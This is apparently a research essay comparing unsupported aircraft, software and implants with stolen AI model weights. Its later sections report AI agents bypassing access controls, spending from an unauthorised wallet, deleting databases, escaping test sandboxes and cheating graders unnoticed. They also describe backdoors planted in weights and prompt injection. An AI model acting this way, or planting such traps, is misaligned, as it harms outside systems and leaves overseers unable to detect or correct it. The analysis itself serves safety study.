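Repairs are slower and riskier without source code, but skill can partly make up for its absence. Skill helps much less when the signing key is missing, because even someone who understands a fault perfectly cannot install the repair unless the device has a security flaw that lets them bypass the signature check.

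### How often do abandoned open-source projects survive?

Open-source software gives outsiders nearly everything they need to keep it working, since anyone may read, change and share the code. But most projects in the best-known study of the subject did not find new core developers after the old ones left.

Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019). For each project, they identified the smallest group of developers whose departure would leave more than half the files without anyone who knew them well. They counted a project as abandoned if everyone in that group had stopped contributing for at least a year.

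By this measure 315 projects, or 16 per cent, had lost their core developers. Of these, 128 (41 per cent) survived because new core developers took over. In a survey by Avelino and colleagues, people who had taken over said they helped mainly because they used the software themselves. Their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the project's official copy.

The survival rate is probably lower among ordinary projects, because the sample included only popular ones. But a project without new developers has not necessarily failed. Some programs are finished, or their users have moved to something better. The study measured whether people kept developing the software, and an abandoned program can keep working for years.

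### The last flying Vulcan

The Vulcan bomber XH558 had plenty of public support. The British charity Vulcan to the Sky restored the 1960 aircraft with donations and lottery money, and it flew again in 2007. It drew crowds at air shows for eight years.

A British operator cannot fly an aircraft like this on its own judgement. The regulator required approved companies to take responsibility for the Vulcan's engineering, and the charity relied on Marshall Aerospace, BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. In May 2015 the charity announced that all three would withdraw at the end of the season. It explained that nobody knew where the next fault might appear, because the aircraft had flown over 10 per cent more hours than any other Vulcan, and that engineers with the right experience were becoming hard to find.

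The charity still considered the aircraft as safe as any other then flying. XH558 was in working order when it made its last flight that October. The loss of its design authority was enough to ground it, even without an accident.

No other Vulcans were flying, so the charity could not learn about cracks from an older aircraft. More volunteers or money could not have supplied that failure data.

### Retinal implants without support

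Second Sight, an American company, made the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a wearable processor, which sent signals to electrodes on the retina.

The company stopped selling the implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, a 2022 IEEE Spectrum investigation by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris, describes what happened next. More than 350 people had the company's implants. Some feared that their glasses or processor would break, because they could no longer rely on the company for replacements. One patient's doctors wanted an MRI scan, but he could not get the safety information he needed from the company.

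Patients could trade spare glasses and processors, much as owners of Fisker cars trade parts, but they could not experiment on the electrodes in their eyes. Removing an implant requires surgery, and leaving it in place may complicate later treatment. The users were also few and scattered across several countries, and the company owned the technical information.

### Five conditions for success

These cases suggest five conditions that help users to manage without a maker. The ratings in the table are rough.

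| Case | Many users | Open information | Freedom to share fixes | Access to working parts | Tolerable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisker Ocean | Thousands | Partial | Partial | Good for hardware, poor for core software | Depends on the part |
| 0patch | Very many | Partial | Yes, for its own code | Good for ordinary programs | Usually |
| LineageOS | Many, on popular phones | Good, except firmware | Yes | Only on unlocked phones | Usually |
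| Open-source projects | Many | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Vulcan XH558 | One aircraft | Held largely by companies | Only with approval | Yes | No |
| Argus II | About 350 | Poor | Limited | Only outside the body | No |

When many people use a technology, selling parts for it is worthwhile and users can learn from each other's experience. These benefits depend on how many working examples there are. The Vulcan, for example, had thousands of supporters but only one aircraft.

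Legal freedom matters as well as information, and users can have one without the other. Fisker's owners could work out how the car's networks operate, but they had no right to the suppliers' code. *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard* (Washington, 2026) describes a California lawsuit over whether people who buy a television can enforce the open-source licences of its software. If they can, car owners might gain the right to some dashboard code, but not to code that suppliers never released under such a licence.

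A known repair is useless if users can't get at the working parts, as with locked phones. The last condition, tolerable errors, most clearly separates the successes from the Vulcan and the Argus II. If a LineageOS update goes wrong, the owner can usually reinstall the old system, but a volunteer who misjudges a repair to a wing or an implant may not be able to correct the mistake.

The open-source study suggests that meeting all five conditions is not enough, because somebody must also want to maintain the technology and have time to do it. Six well-known cases cannot show how much each condition matters.

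### What would a secretive operator give up?

A secretive operator would lose most of the benefit of having other users. It could read a public repair guide or install a published patch, but it could not describe an unusual fault in detail without risking exposure. It also could not join a bulk order, ask a travelling technician for help, or share its own fixes, so nobody outside would test those fixes or find mistakes in them. The same would apply to someone secretly running a stolen AI model, whereas users of open-weight models can discuss problems and fixes in public.

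Secrecy weakens the other conditions less. An operator that holds the working parts can still change them, and it may tolerate errors that a regulator would forbid. A large operator can also use its own fleet to replace some of the missing users. American Lease runs thousands of Fisker Oceans and has a licence to Fisker's software, so it can collect its own failure data and pay its own engineers. A secretive state with thousands of machines could do much the same if it had the code and people who understood it.

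## How much of the failure comes from lost support and how much from a weak operator?

A large operator with money and good engineers may cope without the maker's support, but many operators that lost it had neither. Iran was purging its air force, Angara kept false maintenance records, and many software pirates could not afford a newer computer. Some of their failures would have happened even with full support.

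Good evidence shows that losing support puts aircraft out of use. The best comes from Iraq, which was under no embargo. Its usable F-16 fighters fell from 20 to five in 2020, after the maker's engineers left. The evidence for more frequent crashes among the aircraft that keep flying is much weaker, mainly because crashes are rare.

### Which differences should a fair comparison remove?

The causal question is how the same operator would have fared over the same period if the maker had kept helping. Nobody can observe that, so an investigator needs a comparison, such as the operator's own earlier record or a similar machine that the maker still supported. The comparison is misleading if there is a confounder, meaning some other difference between the two cases that also affects failures.

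| Possible confounder | Example | Can lost support or the embargo cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| War | Iran, 1980–88 | No |
| Purged staff | Iran after 1979 | No, though the maker's technicians leave too |
| Poverty | Countries with much software piracy | Partly, if sanctions reduce incomes |
| Weak regulation | Russia, before and after 2022 | Partly, if regulators relax rules to keep aircraft flying |
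| Old aircraft | Iranian airlines | Yes, if the airline cannot buy new ones |
| Fewer flights | Fleets with many grounded aircraft | Yes |
| Changes in reporting | Russia since 2022 | Partly, if staff hide faults to avoid a grounding |

Adjusting for everything in the table can hide part of an embargo's effect. Fleet age is an example, because an embargo can stop an airline from replacing its old jets. Suppose an embargoed airline with old jets has three fatal accidents per million flights. A similar airline that is free to buy new jets, and does, has one. A third, which could buy new jets but has kept equally old ones, has two. Comparing only the airlines with old jets suggests that the embargo raised the accident rate by half, but its full effect, including the older fleet, was to triple the rate. *Estimating causal effects of sanctions impacts* (2023), a paper on the economic effects of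 sanctions, warns that adding the wrong variable to a regression can absorb part of the effect in this way.

People also disagree about how much fleet age contributes to real crashes. After the An-24 crash at Tynda, the aviation consultant Oleksandr Laneckij told The Moscow Times that aircraft so old would probably have left service without the sanctions. If he is right, the sanctions are partly to blame, even though the crew misread their altitude. But Russian airlines were still flying An-24s in 2021, ten years after the president had called for their early retirement, so sanctions only partly explain why such old aircraft were still in service.

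### Before and after: Iraq's F-16s

The simplest comparison is between the operator's performance before and after support ended, which assumes that nothing else important changed at the same time. That assumption is clearly false for Iran's F-14s, because the embargo, the purge and the war all began within two years. The comparison also lacks a reliable baseline, because the CIA only assumed its starting figure for 1980.

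Iraq is a better test. It bought 36 F-16s under a 2011 deal with the United States, and engineers from Lockheed Martin, the maker, looked after them at Balad Air Base, north of Baghdad. Iraq could still legally get help, but the engineers left in January 2020 because Iran-backed militias were attacking Americans after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

Shafaq News' *Iraq signs $118M F-16 support deal with US firm vectrus* reports that the number of mission-ready jets fell from 20 to five. Iraq Oil Report's *Iraq’s failing F-16 program highlights corruption at Balad Airbase* (2020) describes how this happened. Mechanics could not get spare parts, and their superiors pressed them to sign waivers for parts due for replacement. In July, maintenance crews left a tool in an engine, which wrecked the engine in flight and nearly caused a crash.

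Contractors began returning that September, according to *Iraqi F-16s still not carrying out coalition strikes* (Binnie, 2021). *The End Of Iraq's F-16 Fleet Is A Real Possibility* (The War Zone, 2021) reported that by early 2021 Iraq could put 23 F-16s in the air at once for a parade. A parade is a special effort, so this is weak evidence of how many jets could fly on an average day, but it does show that more than five were working by then.

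Corruption is the main rival explanation. Iraqi officers told Iraq Oil Report that their superiors were inventing training flights to hide the theft of jet fuel. But there was corruption at Balad before the engineers left and after they came back, so it does not easily explain why the fleet declined and recovered when it did.

The flight figures are doubtful. Officials said the base had averaged 12 to 18 training flights a day with Lockheed present and about two without. But with the contractors back, the F-16s made only 299 flights in the first quarter of 2021, or 3.3 a day. Either the fleet had only partly recovered or some of the flights reported earlier never took place.

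In May 2021, after more rocket attacks, Lockheed withdrew its 70 staff from Balad again. The remaining jets still made more than 270 flights between July and September, only about a tenth fewer than in the first quarter, although press reports had predicted that they would probably be grounded. The *Operation Inherent Resolve Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2021), an American oversight report on the campaign against Islamic State, explains that about 25 contractors had moved to Erbil, in northern Iraq. They advised the Iraqi mechanics by video and flew in for day trips.

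The second withdrawal suggests that the maker's engineers can do much of their work from a distance, although the Iraqi mechanics were also more experienced by then. An embargo would also have stopped the video calls and day trips.

In June 2026 Iraq's air force rejected a Forbes report that questioned the readiness of its F-16s. The air force claimed that the jets had made 20,071 flights since December 2014 and that foreign contractors only supervise and supply parts, according to Shafaq News' *Baghdad defends F-16 fleet with records of 20K+ sorties* (2026). Its figures may include other aircraft, because it also said the F-16s had fired 2,753 Hellfire missiles, which Iraq fires from its armed Cessnas.

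### Supported and unsupported aircraft under one operator

An investigator can also compare two types of aircraft that one operator flies at the same time, when only one type has lost its maker's support. Both types then face the same war, budget and corruption. The comparison assumes that the two types are about equally hard to maintain and that the operator cares equally about both.

Iran's 747s did far better than its P-3 patrol aircraft in 1983. But the P-3 carries specialised military equipment, so part of the difference might have existed without an embargo.

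After Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions on Russia cut off parts for Iraq's Russian-made military aircraft. In early 2023 those aircraft were in disrepair, while the Iraqi air force's F-16s were 66 per cent mission capable, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General (2023). The War Zone's *Iraq’s F-16 Fleet Surges In Importance* (2023) noted that the F-16 figure is close to the US Air Force's own, which usually runs from the high 60s to the low 70s.

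But Iraq was also not using its Czech light fighters or its Chinese armed drones for air strikes, and sanctions had not cut off either. Contract problems had held both back in 2021, so some of the Russian aircraft might have been idle even without sanctions.

### Difference-in-differences

The third method combines the other two. It measures how much failures rose among unsupported machines and subtracts the rise among supported ones:

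effect = (U₂ − U₁) − (S₂ − S₁)

U is the number of failures in the unsupported group, S is the number in the supported group, and 1 and 2 mean before and after the loss of support. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally. The method assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had lost support.

In Russia, for example, reported malfunctions between the 2018–2022 average and 2023 rose from at most 22 to about 72 among foreign-made aircraft, and from at least 33 to about 48 among Russian- and Soviet-made ones. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimate of (72 − 22) − (48 − 33) = 35, so lost support would explain about half of the 72 malfunctions.

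More diligent reporting would raise both counts by the same factor, so it is better to divide the two rises than to subtract one from the other. Dividing 3.3 by 1.5 gives 2.2, which suggests that lost support slightly more than doubled the incidents.

Several things could bias this estimate. Russia's own Superjet also relied on Western parts, so part of the comparison group had lost support too. The "before" average includes some months after the invasion. Both make the effect look too small. Extra press interest in Boeings and Airbuses would make it look too large.

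Russia Matters, a Harvard project, calls the effect of sanctions on Russian air safety "ambiguous at best" and objects to alarming totals that mix airline, military and private flying. That is a fair criticism of many headlines, but the Novaya Gazeta Europe counts used here exclude private jets.

The method also works roughly for Iraq. In September 2021 both its F-16s and its Russian-made attack helicopters were flying operations, and by early 2023 only the F-16s were. But the Russian-made fleet may have been in decline before the invasion of Ukraine, since a lack of spares had already grounded its Su-25 jets in early 2021.

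### What can a record without fatal crashes rule out?

Suppose a fleet makes 4 million flights and the normal rate is 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, about the world rate in 2025. The fleet should average 0.8 fatal accidents, or 2.4 if lost support triples the rate. If accidents are independent, the chance of having none is e raised to minus the expected number, which is 45 per cent at the normal rate and still 9 per cent at the tripled rate.

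Russia keeps its traffic statistics secret, so the number of flights by its Western-built airliners can only be estimated. The Aeroflot group carried 26 million passengers in half a year with about half of the main airlines' aircraft, which suggests roughly 100 million passengers a year for the whole country. If 95 per cent of them flew on Western-built jets, with 130 people on each flight, those jets made about 730,000 flights a year, or 3.5 million since the invasion.

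| True rate | Fatal accidents expected in 3.5 million flights | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| World rate | 0.7 | 50% |
| Three times the world rate | 2.1 | 12% |
| Five times | 3.5 | 3% |
| Ten times | 7 | 0.1% |

Russia's apparently clean record therefore makes a fivefold increase unlikely, but it cannot distinguish between no change and a doubling or tripling.

Counting all accidents would be a better test than counting only fatal ones, because there are more of them. IATA's *Safety Report* (2025) gives world rates of 1.34 accidents per million flights in 2022, 1.09 in 2023 and 1.13 in 2024. If the rate for Russia's Western-built jets were about 1.2 per million, they should have had about four accidents since the invasion, or nearly 13 if that rate had tripled. A count of eight or more would point to a tripling. There would be only a 6 or 7 per cent chance of reaching eight if the rate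 had not changed, and a similar chance of falling short of eight if it had tripled.

Nobody seems to have published such a count for these jets. The closest figures are from the German safety company JACDEC, which, according to The Moscow Times, found only a slight increase in serious incidents among all larger civil aircraft in Russia.

### Were Russian-registered aircraft 20 times as dangerous?

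In 2023 Novaya Gazeta Europe published a study of fatal crashes from 2000 to February 24, 2022, a period when Russian airlines still had the makers' support. It found that over 80 per cent involved aircraft registered and maintained in Russia, and concluded that the risk of dying was 20 times higher on those aircraft than on leased ones. This matters because the airlines moved most of their leased jets to the Russian register in 2022.

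The comparison does not separate registration from aircraft type. In April 2022 Russian airlines had about 700 leased aircraft on foreign registers, all foreign-made. Of their other aircraft, about 587 in total, 470 (four in five) were Russian- or Soviet-made. Routes also differed, since many of the old turboprops serve remote Siberian airports.

The figure of 20 also depends on how many passengers each group carried. If Russian-registered aircraft accounted for 80 per cent of the deaths, the risk on them was 20 times higher only if leased aircraft carried five times as many passengers. That is plausible for 2022, but in 2000 Russians still flew mostly on Soviet-designed aircraft. If the two groups carried equal numbers over the whole period, the risk was only four times higher. The newspaper did not publish the passenger split it used.

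The re-registered jets have had no fatal accidents since the invasion. If Russian registration and maintenance alone made an aircraft 20 times as dangerous, they should have had about 14, or four per million flights, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a million. Most of the 20-fold difference must therefore come from aircraft types, routes and the way the newspaper counted passengers, unless the harm from Russian maintenance takes more than four years to appear.

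### Comparisons between countries

The best-known figure for Iran has a similar problem. Bourse & Bazaar's *Old Planes and Few Parts Make Air Travel 5.5 More Times Deadly* (2018) reported 1.89 deaths per million passenger journeys in Iran between 1997 and 2017, compared with 0.34 in the rest of the world. It did not adjust for income, terrain or regulation.

A country can evidently have a very poor air safety record without losing the makers' help. Russian airlines still had full support from Airbus and Boeing in 2021, yet Novaya Gazeta Europe calculated from that year's data that Russia's death rate per passenger was 18 times the American rate. Iran's rate was only 2.3 times Russia's.

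The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that sanctions had caused no grave deterioration in Iranian airlines' safety, and that deaths had fallen in line with international trends. This is consistent with the 5.5-fold figure, because sanctions could have kept Iran's death rate well above the world's while both were falling. Testing this would require comparing Iran's record with the world's before and after the sanctions began.

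No study appears to have directly estimated how sanctions affect airline accidents across many countries, but several address related questions. *Political Turbulence and Aviation Safety* (Faure and Cáceres Malachowski, 2025) analysed accidents worldwide from 1996 to 2022 and found that politically unstable countries had worse aviation safety, even after accounting for other factors. Governments often impose sanctions on unstable countries, so someone who simply compared sanctioned countries with others could blame sanctions for accidents that instability caused.

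*Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, a study of 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016, found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents. Sanctions can reduce an airline's profits, so adjusting for profit could hide part of the sanctions' effect on accidents. Accidents also cost airlines money, so some of the link may come from accidents lowering profits.

The closest study, *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020), is about industrial accidents. It argues that sanctions reduce the risk of accidents because companies use their plants less, but also increase it because companies spend less on safety. It found that accident damage rose under sanctions only in non-democratic countries, and suggests that elected governments have more reason to enforce safety rules. If airlines behave similarly, the harm from sanctions depends partly on the regulator. But a factory that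 cuts costs can usually still get support from the makers of its machines, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when that support is lost.

A better design would compare sanctioned countries with countries that narrowly avoided sanctions. *Estimating causal effects of sanctions impacts* describes a study that did this, using countries spared United Nations sanctions by a veto. The study found that growth suffered only where the sanctions took effect. The same comparison for airlines would include very few countries and even fewer crashes.

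### The evidence in each case

The table shows how well each case supports the claim that losing support itself caused more failures. It lists machines that were out of use separately from machines that failed in use.

| Case | Machines out of use | Failures in use | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows in 2017 | – | Weak | Most victims had a free patch, and the worm barely worked on XP |
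| Pirated software | – | Moderate | Piracy predicted Conficker infections after adjustment for development, but many pirates could have had the patch |
| Iraq's F-16s | Strong | Weak | The fleet declined and recovered as the engineers left and returned |
| Iran's F-14s | Moderate | Very weak | The embargo, purge and war coincided, and nobody knows the flying hours |
| Russia's Western-built airliners | Moderate | Moderate for malfunctions, very weak for fatal crashes | Incidents rose most among foreign-made aircraft |
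| Iran's airlines | Moderate | Weak | The accident rate is high, but only one crash has a documented link to a missing part |
| Russia's Antonovs | Moderate for military aircraft | Weak | The repair plant lacked parts and documents, but was also badly run |
| India's MiG-21s | – | Very weak | India built most of them itself and had help from Moscow |
| Vulcan XH558 | Strong | None | It was in working order when its supporting companies withdrew |

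Germany's MiG-29s fit the same pattern, but they had both a strong operator and organised support, so we cannot tell from their good record how much each contributed.

Lost support and a weak operator can also worsen each other's effects, and then the blame can't be divided exactly. Suppose lost support doubles an airline's accident rate and bad management triples it. An airline with both problems would have six accidents for every one at a well-run, supported airline. Of the five extra accidents, lost support alone would cause one and bad management alone two. The other two would happen only because the airline had both problems.

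The 2018 Iran Aseman crash may have been an accident of that sort. Sanctions kept the airline from getting a warning system that might have prevented the crash, and the airline then failed to arrange extra training, which might have prevented it even without the system.

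## Where does the comparison with stolen model weights hold, and where does it fail?

A stolen AI model would resemble unpatched software more than an embargoed aircraft. It would not wear out, but it would keep its original faults while other people learned to exploit them. A state with its own AI laboratories could probably keep such a model useful. Keeping it from harming outsiders would be harder, and the thief might not try.

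No published study appears to compare stolen models with technology that has lost its maker's support, so the comparison here is untested. The closest work is Muffett's essay *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, which draws on failed attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography and copied music to argue that protecting weights will become less important. The essay covers whether owners can keep control, but not how well the copies work afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens stolen weights to open-weight models, mainly because criminals could misuse both.

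### Eight properties compared

| Property | Embargoed aircraft | Unpatched software | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | Parts wear out | None | None |
| Copies | Vary in quality | Exact | Usually exact |
| What can run short | Parts, engines, technicians | Compatible computers | AI chips, serving software, engineers |
| What changes with time | The aircraft itself | Attackers and surroundings | Attackers, surroundings and tasks |
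| Signs of a fault | Cracks, vibration, warning lights | Often none before an attack | Behaviour that may look normal |
| Shared faults | Within a type or batch | In every copy | In every copy |
| Repair | New part or procedure | Small change to the code | Further training or an outer filter |
| Who is harmed | Mostly crew and passengers | The owner, and others if an attack spreads | The thief, and anyone the model acts on |

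A stolen model has no parts that run out, as Iran's missile batteries did. If a disk fails, the thief can copy the file again. But the stolen copy might not be exact. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who must send the weights, which are very large files, out over the developer's network, and who could do so faster by compressing them. Heavy compression alters the numbers, so the stolen model could behave slightly differently from the one the developer tested.

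Shortages would affect the chips that run the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should focus on computing hardware because controls on distributing weights miss the main problem. A thief without enough chips could run fewer copies, but each would work as well as before. In aviation terms, availability would fall and the failure rate would stay the same.

Serving software could be a bigger obstacle than RAND's short list of requirements suggests. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one contributor guessed that someone with only a labelled list of the weights might need anywhere from many months to millions of years of one person's work. Gemma, Google's open-weight model, took a fair amount of effort to get working properly, even though people had a paper describing it and some faulty code. Another contributor thought a model might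 still work with one of its mathematical functions set wrongly. If so, a thief could mistake an error in the serving software for a weakness in the model.

Contributors also doubted that a thief would face this problem, because anyone who can steal the weights can probably steal some of the code.

### Why unpatched software is the closer match

A Windows 7 computer without the March 2017 patch became easier to attack by May, because attackers then had a working tool to use against it. A stolen model would become more exposed in a similar way. Attackers often use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model will read. If the developer sells access to the same model, attackers can develop an attack there without access to the thief's copy, and it should also work on that copy. The developer may then fix its own version, leaving the thief's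 exposed.

A thief could protect the model by keeping outside text away from it, much as a hospital could protect an MRI scanner by taking it off the network. But a model that cannot read email or the web is less useful.

All copies of a model share its faults, but they won't necessarily fail together. WannaCry sent the same attack to every computer it reached, whereas ten thousand copies of a model working on different tasks would run into a fault at different times, unless they all read the same malicious page or received the same bad instruction.

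The comparison with software fails on repair. ACROS Security can often fix a Windows flaw by replacing a few instructions, because its engineers can find the faulty ones. Engineers usually cannot identify a few weights among billions that make a model too persistent in pursuing its task. They can put a filter around the model or train it further, but further training may also change other behaviour.

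Even harmless further training has brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe, according to research cited in both *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026). Developers have trouble with updates too. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

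A thief who kept the original file could also go back to it, so a bad repair to a model is easier to undo than a bad repair to a wing. But the thief would first have to notice that the repair was bad. Suppose further training fixes one fault and makes five of 1,000 other behaviours worse. A developer with tests for all 1,000 would find the damage, but a thief with a random 50 of those tests would have about a 77 per cent chance of missing all five.

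A thief who leaves the model alone avoids this risk, and also avoids any bad updates from the developer.

### Faults that OpenAI found months later

A misbehaving model can be harder to notice than a crashed computer because it may still finish its task, but by means that nobody approved. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

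In one case, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model OpenAI was using to grade the agent's work did not consistently flag this behaviour. In another case, on June 26, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

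Customers did not run into most of these faults. The six cases that OpenAI published on September 16 all arose in training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. But GPT-5.6 was in public use by July, when developers reported that it had deleted files and whole databases without permission, according to an AI-generated summary, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Someone who stole a GPT-5.6 model that month would not have had OpenAI's report on the wallet until October.

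OpenAI's response would only partly have helped such a thief. The company extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. A thief who read the report could take similar precautions. OpenAI also improved how it grades models' behaviour during training, which may make later models safer but doesn't change a copy that already exists.

A thief who sees a stolen model malfunction may not be able to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. The thief could keep logs and would know which tools the agent had, but might not have the documentation. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that OpenAI's training rewarded agents for cheating when the scoring program failed to spot it. Checking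 this would require OpenAI's training records.

A developer also learns from its customers. OpenAI used AI models to review past conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. A thief with few users would have far fewer conversations to search.

A thief who runs a stolen model on few tasks might not meet a rare fault for a long time, just as a small airline seldom sees a cracked fitting. The thief is no more likely than the developer to meet the fault on any given task, so if the fault is minor, the lack of data about it hardly matters. If it is severe, the thief may first learn of it from the damage it causes.

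Even developers probably miss some escapes. In many of the escapes from test environments that OpenAI has described, the model broke out to report that it had finished its task. The blog thezvi pointed out that a model that escaped for another reason might go unnoticed. Detection may also be getting harder. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests, the written reasoning of its newer model Astra revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

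The consequences of several of these incidents fell on outsiders, including the government website and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, whose systems OpenAI's agents had breached during another evaluation. An airline that flies with a bad part puts its own jets, crews and customers at risk. But a thief's agent could damage someone else's systems without harming the thief, who might then see no reason to repair the agent and could honestly report that the model was working well.

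### Who would steal a model, and could they look after it?

The failure rate would also depend on who stole the model and what they wanted it for. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post labelled as hastily written, Banerjee considers possible motives. Selling public access would probably be unprofitable, because a country such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. A state could use the model for surveillance or weapons development. It would be unlikely to publish the weights, because exposing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations.

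Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research. If the model made research five times as fast, a laboratory that was behind could do two and a half years of work in six months.

Long-term support would matter less to that thief. Iran flew its F-14s for decades after the Americans left, but a laboratory trying to catch up might replace a stolen model within a year. However, the developer would have had little time to find an unreleased model's faults, so the thief would get it with most of them still in place.

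There is a good argument that a stolen model would misbehave more often than the developer's copy. The thief would not get the developer's later corrections and might lack the records needed to make its own. RAND (2026) treats a developer's algorithms as a separate asset that needs its own protection, so stealing the weights does not automatically give the thief the know-how. The thief would also lack the safeguards outside the model. Many of these exist to stop misuse, which Rescorla (2026) considers impractical to prevent among sophisticated users. But monitoring also catches accidents, so the thief would have to build a replacement.

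A state with its own AI laboratories, however, would be in a position like that of Israel or South Africa, which already had skilled aircraft engineers when their embargoes began. Its researchers would already know how to train, test and correct models. Much safety research is public, as are OpenAI's 19 incident reports. Banerjee also expects that anyone who can steal a model's weights has probably stolen many of the developer's algorithmic secrets. And the thief would already have the finished product, unlike an engineer trying to copy a turbine blade.

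This second argument is strongest for the states that would gain least from a stolen model. By early 2026, Chinese developers had brought open-weight models to within a year of the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A country that close to the frontier could maintain a stolen model but would gain only months of progress, unless the model greatly sped up its research. A country without comparable developers would gain more, but its position would be closer to Iran's in 1979.

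A model stolen by a state with leading laboratories would probably keep doing useful work, but there is less reason to think it would behave safely. OpenAI took months to discover some serious cases of unsafe behavior, even though it had the training records, the monitoring and the staff. The company said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A thief with good engineers might therefore be only a little worse than the developer at keeping the model safe, partly because the developer does not do this very well.

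### Traps in the weights

Technicians from Hughes reportedly sabotaged 16 of Iran's Phoenix missiles before leaving Iran in 1979. An AI developer could similarly put a trap in a model's weights, and anyone who stole the weights would copy the trap too. Such a trap is usually called a backdoor, which Microsoft (2026) describes as a hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the weights during training.

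In a footnote, Banerjee suggests a mild version, in which the developer would train the model to react to a secret phrase. If a foreign state later published the model or sold access to it, the developer could enter the phrase to check whether the model was its own. This would identify a stolen copy without damaging it, but it wouldn't expose a copy that a state kept to itself, because the developer couldn't send that copy a message.

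Harmful traps are also possible. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, planted backdoors in five open-weight models that made them insert malicious code into particular software projects but otherwise behave normally. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) found that a small group of neurons, the simple computing units inside a model, can hold a hidden payload with only limited effects on ordinary answers. Both works are warnings about attackers who tamper with models that other people use, but a developer could set the same kind of trap for a thief.

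Developers have a strong reason not to plant harmful traps in their models' weights. The Hughes technicians sabotaged weapons that only Iran would use, whereas an AI company's customers use the same weights that a thief would steal. A harmful trap would put those customers at risk if someone else discovered the trigger. Origin, a company research blog, draws a parallel with a suspected backdoor in a cryptographic standard. In 2012 someone changed a constant in Juniper's firewalls so that they could use the standard's weakness to eavesdrop. The blog acknowledges that nobody has definitively confirmed the original backdoor.

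*HoneypotNet* describes a trap that appears in copies made by querying a model, so it would not affect a thief who took the weights. No AI company is publicly known to have put a harmful trap in a model it sells.

A thief might still worry about a backdoor. In a separate post, Banerjee calls this the problem of integrity, meaning whether a system is free from secret or unauthorised changes. Ordinary tests are little use for finding a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* found that the edits it studied leave a structure in the weights that can help detect them, so a state's researchers could search for known kinds of backdoor.

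The same paper recommends signed records of a model's origin and later changes. A thief who obtained such a record could use it to check that nobody had altered the file since the developer signed it, but not that the developer had left the model free of traps. A state might therefore keep a stolen model away from its most sensitive work even if the model contained no trap.

### Open-weight models as a test

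Open-weight models are the closest available test, because outsiders already run them without the developer's servers or staff. Their developers usually keep the training code and data private, so users lack many of the records that a thief would also lack. Users also inherit the model's flaws, and the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update but cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month.

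Skilled outsiders can do demanding work with these models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to analyse a security breach. It ran the model on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed within the company.

How safely outsiders run open-weight models is much less clear. Casper and colleagues report that it is hard to track where the models spread and how people use them. They also describe thousands of versions whose creators deliberately disabled the safeguards. Those versions are evidence of potential misuse, but they do not show how often a model goes wrong for someone trying to use it properly.

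Incident counts also do not show whether closed models misbehave more than open-weight ones. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, most of them probably from real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Both companies looked for misbehaviour and published some of what they found, but a company running an open-weight model may do neither.

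Even a good safety record for open-weight models would apply only partly to stolen ones.

| | Open-weight model | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Published instructions, though often no training data or code | Public papers and whatever else the thief took |
| User community | Open discussion of faults and fixes | Only people who know about the theft |
| New versions | Free to download when the developer releases them | Another theft, or the thief's own work |
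| Preparation for outside use | The developer expects others to modify the model | The developer may rely on safeguards outside the weights |

All four differences favour the open-weight user. Getting a new version could be especially hard for a thief, because a developer that discovers a theft will probably tighten its security. Banerjee suggests that a state might have only one chance to steal a model, but would not be surprised if it had many. The thief could also switch to an open-weight model once those catch up.

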